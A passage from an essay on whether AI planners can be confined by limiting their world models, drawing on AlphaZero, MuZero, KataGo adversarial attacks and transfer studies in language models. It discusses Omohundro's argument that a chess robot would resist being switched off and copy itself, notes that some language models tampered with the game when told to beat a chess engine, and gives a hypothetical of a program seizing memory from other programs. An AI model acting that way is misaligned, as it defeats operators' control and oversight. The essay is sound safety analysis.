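- The hospital can call in an off-duty nurse (30 minutes).
- With an extra nurse, staff can open a spare recovery bay (20 minutes).

A* can use zero as its estimate of the remaining staff time, because zero is never an overestimate. It tries the discharge first, then adds the porter, and this plan frees a recovery bed using 25 minutes of staff time. The search stops there because calling in the nurse alone would take 30 minutes.

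With the fact about the ward manager deleted, the same code returns the 50-minute plan with the nurse. It can't find the 25-minute plan, however fast the computer. The porter is still in the model but no longer helps, because no ward bed ever becomes empty.

This small example shows a limit of confining a planner through its world model. The deletion removed one plan, but the scheduler still got a free bed by another route. Preventing that outcome would require deleting every route to it, which is easy in a model with four facts and much harder in one with four million.

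### How AlphaZero and MuZero search

DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a general search method with knowledge it has learned for itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, which serves as a suggestion, and an estimate of who will win. The network guides a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations, 800 per move during training.

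1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the search follows the tree downwards, picking the move with the highest score at each position.
2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds the position and runs the network on it.
3. *Backup.* It carries the network's estimate back up the path and updates the average value of every move along the way.

The score in the first step comes from this formula, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) give in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*:

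$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value that move $a$ has led to so far, $P$ is the network's suggestion, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried a move. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few tries. After 25 simulations, a position might look like this, with 1 standing for a certain win and 0 for a certain loss:

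| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.30 | 8 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The search tries A again. Suppose this leads to a position the network rates as lost. A's average falls to 0.56 and its score to 0.78, so the next simulation tries B. When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

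Nothing in the formula is specific to chess, and its variables could stand for drugs or timetables. Silver and colleagues used nearly identical settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The parts specific to each game were the rules supplied by programmers, the format for describing boards and moves, and the separately trained network. The chess network takes in 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, while the Go network takes in 17 grids of 19 by 19, so the chess network can't take a Go board as input. Each trained copy plays only one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first system to show that a program can be both general and strong, which is true of the method but not of any one trained copy.

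Knowledge can also replace much of the search. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second when it beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, which examined 70 million.

Its successor MuZero has to learn the rules as well. AlphaZero used them to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaces all three inside its search tree with a learned model, and needs the real game only for the list of legal moves in the current position. The model turns the board into a list of numbers and predicts how a move would change them. MuZero trains the model only to predict the score, the winner and the moves its search chooses, so the numbers don't have to represent a board. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model only has to capture what its purpose requires.

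| Part | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search and selection formula | Shared by all games | Shared by all games |
| Consequences of a move | Supplied rules | Learned for one game |
| Suggested moves and position values | Learned for one game | Learned for one game |
| Content of the world model | The exact board | Whatever helps predict play and results |

MuZero therefore allows a fairly direct test of whether the world model limits the search. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let it search for up to 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it played about as well as a search that used the true rules. In Atari video games, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, and they suggest that the model was less accurate there. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined this in one Atari game and two simple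 control tasks. The model's predictions were worse for ways of playing that differed more from those that had produced its training data, which limited how much MuZero could improve by planning. The network's suggestions partly made up for this by steering the search towards moves that the model predicted well. So even within one game, a planner can be much weaker in situations unlike those it trained on, and searching longer doesn't fix this.

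### What a capable agent must know

Programmers gave AlphaZero its world model and designed MuZero to learn one. Many other systems have no separate world model and simply learn which action to take. If such a system could become a good all-round planner without knowing how its surroundings work, limiting world models would achieve little. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that it can't, given certain assumptions:

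- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way in the same circumstances.
- The agent can take on any goal made up of a chain of at most $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such chains. Its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, so $\delta$ measures how far it falls short.

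The proof shows how to extract a world model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing its actions. Suppose a certain type of operation overruns 30% of the time, and you want to infer this rate from a theatre scheduler's behaviour alone. You let it choose between two goals for the next ten such operations, either at most $r$ overruns or more than $r$. The two options begin with different actions, so its first action reveals its choice. When $r$ is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance, so an ideal planner picks it. When $r$ is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so the planner switches. From this switch, you can infer that the overrun rate is between about 26% and 35%. With a hundred operations, the same method narrows the range to about one percentage point.

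Real agents make mistakes, which blurs the switching point. For a true probability $P$ and an extracted estimate $\hat{P}$, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the agent handles chains of 101 subgoals at least 90% as well as possible, you can recover a true probability of 0.3 to within 0.07. The longer the chains an agent can handle, the more accurate its knowledge must be, even if it fails fairly often.

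Richens and colleagues also tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents broke the fourth assumption because they failed completely at some goals of every length. The extracted models still had low average errors, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer chains. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the third assumption and proves similar results for agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random. When agents choose partly at random, the extracted model is less accurate and $\delta$ must be below one half.

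Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, but not how likely. It will make the same choice whether the chances are 51% against 49% or 99% against 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of an ideal agent of this type. A short-sighted agent could still have learned a world model, perhaps from data that its makers used for another purpose.

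### Does a smaller world model make a safer planner?

The theorem also implies that a system whose behaviour doesn't encode an accurate model of a domain must do badly at some multi-step goals there. This is good support for confining a planner by limiting its world model, but the system may still do well at other goals. A scheduler that knows almost nothing about hospital finance can't pursue just any financial goal it is given, but it might have memorised one trick that reliably inflates the budget. Limiting the world model therefore protects better against general competence in a domain than against one particular bad outcome.

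The theorem also allows an agent to be very wrong about unlikely transitions, so we can't use it to determine whether a capable scheduler's world model includes a route to an outcome that almost never occurs.

A small world model also does little to restrict a planner to particular goals because, as Wentworth argued about heuristics, what helps with one goal in a domain usually helps with others. Richens and colleagues go further, pointing out that an accurate model is enough to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective without more data.

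Moving to a new environment takes more knowledge than taking on a new goal in a familiar one. They combine their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt to show that an agent can perform ideally on every goal in one environment without knowing which of two linked variables causes the other. For instance, a hospital scheduler might know that late starts and staff shortages tend to occur on the same days. That is enough for planning in that hospital as it runs now, but in a hospital that works differently, the scheduler may need to know whether the shortages cause the late starts. This is mildly encouraging for confinement, because a planner can excel in one environment without the knowledge it would need in another.

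All this depends on developers being able to keep the world model small, but a language model's is already large. A scheduler built on a language model starts with information about ward managers, rival clinics and budget committees. Its developers would have to remove that information, which is a different and harder task than leaving it out.

A planner may also learn facts it lacks. In the four-fact example with the ward manager deleted, the scheduler could be given another action, asking a nurse how wards free up beds, which takes 5 minutes. The answer restores the missing fact and gives the scheduler a plan that takes 30 minutes in all, compared with 50 for the plan with the off-duty nurse. Plain A* wouldn't choose to ask unless its model already included the possibility that asking can reveal new options. But many planners learn as they go. MuZero starts without knowing the rules, and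 *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) describes how it keeps improving by using both its experience and the results of its own planning. Richens and colleagues expect agents to need this kind of learning wherever the world is too complicated to model in advance, although an agent can learn this way no faster than it can interact with its surroundings.

A limited world model confines a planner only while the model stays limited. Developers could freeze the model after training, but a hospital scheduler with a frozen model will get worse as the hospital changes. They could instead restrict what the planner observes, but that is also difficult because even a calendar contains information about people, such as which surgeons ignore their start times.

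### Giving a search a new goal

If a search takes its goal as an input, someone could change the goal and leave everything else alone. Wentworth proposed using this for safety in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Engineers would look inside a trained network, find its search process and its internal concept of something like "what the user intends", and connect the search directly to that concept. The proposal assumes that the network contains such a search and that its concepts resemble ours closely enough for us to find them. Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because aiming one at a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

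Being able to swap a planner's goal makes it harder to confine the planner by limiting that goal. If safety engineers can swap it, a thief or a careless operator can too, and the original small goal then offers no protection.

A retargeted search may work poorly if other parts of the program are still adapted to the old goal. Suppose the blood van now has to go to the park. If the program recalculates its straight-line estimates, the park gets a score of 3 and A* goes there at once. If the program uses a stored table of estimates to the hospital, the park keeps its score of 15, and A* examines the market, the bridge and the hospital before it tries the park, which is only three minutes away. The delay is trivial on a map of five places, but in a search with billions of options it could make the planner useless.

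One commenter on Wentworth's proposal pointed out that Stockfish's search is retargetable in principle, but its speed comes from specialised rules for judging whether a move helps to win and a huge table of solved endgames. If someone retargeted it to end up with as many pawns as possible, the rules would favour the wrong moves and the table would be useless. AlphaZero would have a similar problem because its move suggestions and position values are all about winning, but the rules of chess it uses in its search would still be correct. MuZero might be worse off, since its world model had to learn only what matters for winning. This suggests that training a world model for one purpose could help confine a planner, because the model may be of little use for other purposes. That would need testing before anyone relied on it, since a model that predicts the winner well may also contain information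 about the pawns.

Rohin Shah doubted that retargeting would work on the systems that matter most. He argued that a network can't compare $10^{100}$ plans but might compare ten, or a million, in which case most of the skill lies in proposing good plans. Changing the goal it uses to compare plans wouldn't change which ones it proposes. Wentworth answered that a search that handles subproblems already accepts many goals, so engineers would need to replace only the outermost one. Shah agreed that a trained system could plausibly work this way and said he had no strong reason to expect retargeting to fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a minor part.

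Their disagreement is largely about where subgoals come from. A Go program doesn't have to invent its options, because the rules list them and a few moves can decide a game. A hospital planner could consider anything from pressing a key to building a new wing, and it can't make progress until it comes up with a subgoal such as "free a ward bed first". People wrote this kind of guidance into GPS's table of differences and actions, which makes it look like domain knowledge. Wentworth's method of relaxing the problem makes it look more like part of the search. It may be a bit of both, a skill at breaking problems down that improves with practice and only partly depends on the subject.

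If a planner's skill at choosing subgoals is mostly knowledge about hospitals, it will be of little use in planning for airlines. If it is mostly a general skill, limiting the world model gives weaker protection than the A* example suggests, because anyone who supplies the missing facts immediately gets an expert planner. A variant of the relearning test could help distinguish these cases by giving a trained planner and an untrained one the same complete world model of a domain new to both, then measuring how much better the trained one does.

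## What do superhuman game-playing systems show?

AlphaZero plans better than any human at chess, shogi and Go, but each trained copy can play only one of these games. This is probably the best-known evidence that strong planning can stay narrow. How far it supports confinement depends on why AlphaZero is narrow, and on whether the same reasons would apply to a system doing useful work in a hospital.

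### One recipe, sixty networks

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, each starting from random play. The chess network overtook Stockfish after four hours, and the shogi network overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two. This took a lot of computing, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. In 2017 the trained networks played 100-game matches at a minute a move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) then reported longer matches, with three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move.

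| Game | Opponent | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% wins |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% wins |

AlphaGo Zero was DeepMind's own previous program and the strongest Go player known at the time, which may explain the smaller margin.

MuZero, which had to learn the rules, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari games. Its median score was 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's score, and it beat the previous best system in 42 of the games. Each game again had its own network, so the same training method produced sixty networks that could each play one game.

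AlphaZero's tree search is general, but programmers wrote it by hand, so its generality doesn't support Yudkowsky's argument, which is about what training produces. Training did produce the move suggestions and position values, and these can be very useful even with hardly any search. MuZero, for example, played Atari games well with a single simulation per move. If AlphaZero's *learned* skill is general, its move suggestions and position values should be useful in other games.

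### Moving a network to another game

*General Board Game Concepts* (2021) explains that moving a network's suggestions between games requires compatible formats for both the positions and the moves. AlphaZero's chess and Go networks use incompatible formats, so a fair test of transfer between them has to fix that first.

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, transferred networks between games in Ludii, a program that describes over 500 board games in a common format. They used networks that accept boards of any size and matched inputs that have the same meaning in both games, such as the locations of the first player's pieces. Each network trained on one game for 20 hours, then played a second game against a network that had trained on the second game for 20 hours.

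Networks transferred to a different game usually won close to 0% of the time. Networks from three kinds of shogi did better at a fourth, Hasami Shogi, winning between 20% and 50% of the time. Changing the board's shape or the winning condition within one game also tended to ruin performance. Changing only the board's size hurt performance much less, and networks moved from a small board to a large one often beat the network trained on the large board.

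The most striking success was a network trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, which won 97% of its games at full shogi. This is less impressive than it sounds, because games on small boards run faster, so a network gets through more training in 20 hours, and the full shogi network was probably still weak. The result does show that much of the knowledge useful in one game is also useful in the other, which few people would doubt.

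The transferred networks then trained for another 20 hours on the new game, so this part of the experiment is a rough version of the relearning test. A general skill should give a network a head start in nearly every game. In games about making a line of pieces, transfer often helped and never did severe harm. But networks that moved from Diagonal Hex to Hex often did far worse than networks that had never seen another game, even after the extra training. Both games are about connecting pieces, but Diagonal Hex counts only diagonal connections and Hex only orthogonal ones, so what the networks had learned in the first game apparently hindered them in the second.

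These results suggest that AlphaZero-style training mostly adds knowledge of particular games. The experiments were small, though, and they used search that programmers had written, so they couldn't show whether search that a network had *learned* would transfer.

### Blind spots in a superhuman Go program

The skill can be narrow even within one game. KataGo is an open-source Go program that, like AlphaZero, learns by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

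The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hard-coded rule about passing, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They trained another adversary, which found a more interesting weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

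The adversary won 97% of games against a KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play far beyond human strength. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. The adversary played so poorly otherwise that amateurs beat it easily. A Go expert on the team learned the method from its games and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

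Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first, KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training. For the second, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. For the third, the team built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

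| Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. All the other attacks in the table used rings. The defences had some effect. Each defended network learned to beat the adversaries it trained against, and the new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. But networks that had learned to handle earlier rings kept losing to slightly different ones, which people find no harder to deal with.

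Yudkowsky proposed testing for a deep method by trying a system on an example slightly outside its training data. KataGo fails this test on one of the most basic questions in Go, whether a group of stones is safe. Yudkowsky's argument implies that hard training should find a method that always works for recurring subproblems like this one, which comes up in nearly every game. KataGo's method nearly always works, but it fails when the stones form a ring. This is good evidence that a system can far surpass humans with fairly shallow patterns and a lot of search.

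Novices can easily learn to avoid this weakness, though one could object that the test is unfair because an attacker who played millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion might find embarrassing weaknesses too. The cause is less clear. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, because the vision transformer had the same weakness and a program that only plays itself may never explore such positions. If they are right, the finding may not apply to systems that learn in other ways.

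The KataGo results are only partly encouraging for confinement. They make it more believable that a superb theatre scheduler could have no useful knowledge of finance. But they also suggest that the same scheduler might outperform every human planner for a year, then produce a disastrous list in the first week that differs from its training in a way nobody thought important.

### What games leave out

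Board games make narrow planning unusually easy to achieve. AlphaZero was given the exact rules, and MuZero could learn them through play because the games always followed them. Every game has a clear result, and the only available actions are legal moves. Practice requires only computing power, so the networks could play millions of games.

A hospital offers none of this. Staff may disagree about whether a day in the operating theatres went well, and the theatre scheduler would need about 2,700 years to practise on a million real days. Its makers would need to simulate a hospital, and they would have to guess some of its rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that earlier planners of this type needed known rules or an accurate simulator, which had kept them from being used directly in robotics, industrial control and digital assistants.

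Perhaps the most important difference is that training on chess doesn't reward a network for learning about anything else. Knowing about ward managers wouldn't help AlphaZero win more games, and would use capacity it needs for chess. But the scheduler might produce better lists if it learned about ward managers, flu seasons and the politics of the surgical department. In work like this, training for better results pushes a system towards broader knowledge, so its developers have to keep it narrow deliberately, and it may perform worse as a result.

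*DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) suggests giving planners abstract models that leave out most details. Someone trying to leave an unfamiliar building doesn't need to imagine the colour of the bathroom tiles. They only need to know that if they go into a bathroom, they will probably have to come out again. Engineers could similarly try to make the hospital more like a board game by reducing the scheduler's world to theatres, patients, staff and time slots.

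If that model were good enough, the argument from games would apply quite well, and the scheduler could become superhuman without any information about ward managers. Building such a model seems feasible for timetabling, but much less feasible for running a company or doing original biology, where nobody can say in advance which details the model must include.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in March 2008 that even the goal of playing chess could be dangerous. In the transcript of his talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that a chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers were very careful.

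Omohundro's argument starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A chess robot can't play when it is switched off. Suppose it expects to win 900 more games if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. Any action that reduces the chance of a switch-off by one percentage point adds nine wins to the total it expects. Copies of itself on other machines would protect it further, and more computing power would improve its play. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors. He expected barriers to fail because the robot would treat each one as another problem to solve.

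AlphaZero and its successors became superhuman at chess without doing any of this. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, explains why one shouldn't expect them to. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the options its makers defined. AlphaZero's world model contains positions and legal moves, but nothing that represents whether the computer is on or off. Its search therefore can't compare the two, and more computing power only lets it search the same tree more deeply.

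The post concedes that the case is different for a program with options beyond chess, such as a military drone that has learned chess but can still identify and kill people. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. Omohundro's argument holds for a planner whose model includes its own off switch and whose actions can affect that switch, while the reply holds for a planner without these features. If Omohundro meant literally that his argument applies to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, he was mistaken, because AlphaZero became extremely powerful at chess without a model of itself. A robot that moves physical pieces on a table would need to represent more of its surroundings, but it would not necessarily need to represent the plug that powers it.

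People who agree that chess programs are safe disagree about why. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a LessWrong post, argues that these programs aren't really trying to win, since they don't seek out extra games or bait weaker opponents into mistakes. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that chess programs do pursue a goal and are safe because they have so few possible actions. One can list every move a chess program could make and check that none is dangerous.

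That method is hard to extend even to the theatre scheduler, because nobody can check $8 \times 10^{81}$ timetables one by one. One could still argue that no ordering of the patients is very dangerous, but that requires a judgement about what effects a timetable can have in a hospital, which we don't need to make for chess moves.

The post's author answered that the training environment needs to be narrow, rather than the number of outputs small. The author didn't expect a language model trained to play chess well to develop a desire to win at anything else. This could be true, but it is a prediction about how a goal generalises. The model would still have any knowledge it already had of things beyond the board, and any ability to act on it. Some language models have tampered with the game when told to beat a chess engine.

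A program can also affect things that it doesn't represent. Suppose certain moves by a chess program lead to complicated positions that use up the computer's memory, and the operating system responds by closing other programs. The chess program then has more memory, searches further and wins more often, so training reinforces those moves. It would learn by trial and error to take memory from other programs without representing them. A cap on its memory would prevent this, but the hypothetical case shows that a narrow world model rules out only *planned* side effects.

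### Does breadth cost strength?

General AI models now use one network to play many games and to do nearly everything else they do. Researchers usually compare chess players by Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% against them. Ratings from different tests use different scales, so only large gaps between them are informative.

In 2025, general-purpose language models were poor chess players. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on its low setting, a rating of 758. Around the same time, Chessdom reported that the chess engine Stockfish had passed 3,700. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models, and none could beat a program that plays at the level of a human amateur. Some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random.

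Language models have improved quickly since. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a large gain from the Gemini 2.5 models to Gemini 3. *Game Arena* (2026) compared ten leading models from February 2026 and rated Gemini 3 Pro at 1,325 on its internal scale, against 773 for xAI's Grok 4. The differences appeared mainly after the opening, when models could no longer rely on memorised moves.

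The best recent comparison is *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), which introduces QUEEN, a language model specially trained in chess. QUEEN reached 2,697 on the chess website Lichess's rating scale, more than 450 points above the Gemini model tested and more than 600 above OpenAI's Sol. The Gemini model's rating was a little below 2,250, roughly the level of a strong club player. Leela, an open-source chess program in the style of AlphaZero, was stronger than all three.

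The broad systems are weaker at chess than the specialists, but breadth may not be the cause. They have had far less chess training than Leela and lack its tree search. More training helps a great deal. QUEEN gained 915 points over seven rounds of training on the results of searches, and *ChessArena* found that chess training brought a small language model close to much larger ones. A fair test would give two networks of the same size the same chess training and teach one of them many other things as well.

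The playing strength a model loses by being general may also matter less than these ratings suggest. Stockfish is free, and a general model that can use a computer could download it and play its moves. The model would then play chess as well as the specialist and still be able to plan in other domains.

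## Does planning learned in one domain transfer to others?

Networks trained on one board game mostly lose their skill when they move to another, but their training included nothing except board positions. Language models are a more relevant case, because a developer who wanted a theatre scheduler today would probably start from one. Such a model has already learned from text on nearly every subject, in a stage called *pretraining*. Researchers test transfer by training the model further in one domain and measuring its scores in others. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found results ranging from useful gains to complete failure.

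The further training is either reinforcement learning or *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

### What a good transfer test needs

To test whether planning transfers to a domain, that domain has to be absent from the training. With a language model, the experimenter can ensure this for training done after pretraining, but not for pretraining itself.

The result also needs to be compared with that of the same model without the extra training. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to translate planning problems into a formal language so that a separate program could solve them. The model scored 48% on trip planning, which it wasn't trained on, while an older method that also used a solver scored 16%. But the older method used a different model, GPT-4o, so this comparison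 doesn't show how much the training added.

The hardest requirement is to separate planning from everything else that affects a score, such as answering in the right format, persisting for longer or reasoning more carefully in general. Simple arithmetic sometimes helps, as with *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to teach models to plan holidays. Before training, Qwen3-32B submitted a plan for 41.9% of requests and met every constraint for 0.6%. After training, those figures were 99% and 47%. If the model had only learned to submit plans more often, without improving them, its success rate would have risen to about 1.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from better plans.

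A model can also have a skill that doesn't fully show when the format changes. A coding agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the program that passes its commands to a computer. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on software repairs using a scaffold called OpenHands. When the model ran in OpenHands, fine-tuning raised the share of a set of real bugs it fixed from 25.2% to 49.7%, a gain of about 25 points. In a much simpler scaffold, the share rose from 14.0% to 20.4% on the same bugs, a gain of about 6 points.

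Unfamiliar words can also lower planning scores. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave a language model block-stacking puzzles and gradually replaced the terms for the blocks' positions. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, although the possible moves and the best solutions stayed the same. A low score in a new domain may therefore reflect trouble with its vocabulary as well as with planning.

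Most of the experiments below also measure performance only right after training, so they would fail to detect a general planner that starts badly in a new domain but learns it unusually fast.

### Ten planning domains and a score of zero

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. It uses PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. A PDDL file lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the actions, along with what each action requires and changes. In a hospital problem, for example, "move patient to ward" might require an empty ward bed and free a recovery bed. Because the file contains everything the planner needs to know, PDDL problems test planning largely separately from knowledge.

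In one study, researchers fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 solved problems from ten domains, including stacking blocks, running a ferry and parking cars. A program checked whether each of the model's plans would work. On new problems from the same ten domains, 82.9% of the plans were valid, but none were valid on 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

Belcamino and colleagues then tried three variations to find out what the model had learned.

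| Version | Valid plans, ten trained domains | Valid plans, two new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.9% | 0% |
| Meaningless names | 71.4% | 0% |
| Compact plan format | 72.2% | 0% |
| Compact format, then reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 0% |

In the version with meaningless names, every object and action got an arbitrary label such as "a_0", and the labels changed from one problem to the next. The model could therefore not predict what an action did from a name like "drive", or from what "a_0" had done in an earlier problem. Its average success rate fell by 11.5 points, but the effect varied widely between domains. Success fell from 98% to 0% in a maintenance domain but rose from 90% to 100% in stacking blocks.

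The compact format removed the step numbers, brackets and end marker from the plans but left the actions unchanged. Success at stacking blocks fell from 90% to 4%, although a system that understands what the actions do should handle this change easily.

The last version was a model trained for one round on compact plans and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model received a full reward for any plan that reached the goal, a tenth of that for a valid plan that didn't, and a small penalty for attempting a forbidden action. This removed any incentive to copy the wording of the example plans. Success at stacking blocks recovered to 92%, but success in the new domains stayed at zero.

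When the model failed in the new domains, its plans mostly had the correct syntax and seldom broke the rules about when an action is allowed, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So the model had carried over some ability to read the rules of an unfamiliar domain, but not the ability to work towards a goal there. This result is very encouraging for anyone who hopes to confine planning.

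The result also comes from one very small model, two new domains and a single training run. Belcamino and colleagues present it as strong evidence of a transfer gap in their own set-up and leave open whether larger models or more varied training would close it. A score of zero also doesn't rule out partial progress. They report that the untrained model earned almost no reward when they tried to start reinforcement learning from it, so it may well have scored zero on the new domains too. Training could then have moved it halfway to a working plan without changing its score.

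*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports a very different outcome with problems in the same formal language. A system trained on seven domains succeeded almost as often on four others, with a gap of about five to eight percentage points. But the trained model only chooses which of 21 helper agents should work on a problem next, and a separate planning program appears to do the search. A ready-made search procedure works in a new domain once someone supplies a description of that domain, as A* did with roads and recovery beds. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether *learned* planning transfers, but it suggests that a scheduler with a search program attached may not stay in its own domain.

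### Sokoban, shopping and a simulated laboratory

Formal planning problems are a small corner of what AI agents do. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, used four text-based environments that are closer to ordinary agent work:

- ALFWorld, which simulates chores around a house
- WebShop, where the agent looks for a product that fits a customer's request
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck
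- SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning in one environment at a time, then tested it in the other three. Before this, they gave the model supervised training on examples from every environment except Sokoban, because without it the model almost never succeeded in the laboratory. The table shows success rates, with the trained environment in italics.

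| Trained on | House | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| House | *82.5%* | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Shop | 17.0% | *67.0%* | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | *49.8%* | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | *38.2%* |

Liu and colleagues found that training on either Sokoban or household chores lowered success in the laboratory, from 18.0% to 13.0% after Sokoban and to 10.0% after chores. Every other score outside the trained environment also fell. They emphasise that Sokoban training led to better laboratory results than household training, even though household chores look much more like laboratory work.

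The house resembles the laboratory most closely, but training in it was the worst preparation for the laboratory, which suggests that the transfer of planning skill does not depend on surface resemblance. Liu and colleagues found that the environments that did the least harm tended to show the agent a lot of information at each step and to require long sequences of actions. Four environments are too few to establish this, so the researchers tested part of it by adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw in training. The model succeeded in the house 25.8% of the time after shop training with the extra text, 17.0% after shop training without it, and 21.9% before any shop training. Having to ignore distractions apparently stopped the model from relying on the peculiarities of one environment.

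Training an agent in a narrow domain, then, doesn't automatically make it a better planner in other domains, and may make it slightly worse. But the losses are far too small to count as confining its planning to that domain. The model trained on household chores went from very poor to quite good at them and kept more than half of its success rate everywhere else.

### From office work to software engineering

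Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report the most striking positive result in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs and additions to real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

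The software test has 731 tasks, so a gain of 5.8 points is about 42 extra successes. Ritchie and colleagues count 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, which implies that it failed about 35 that it had solved before training. Many results changed in both directions for a modest net gain, but the difference between gains and losses is too large to be chance. The model also improved on two outside tests of tool use, from 22.2% to 31.8% on one and from 55.7% to 59.2% on the other.

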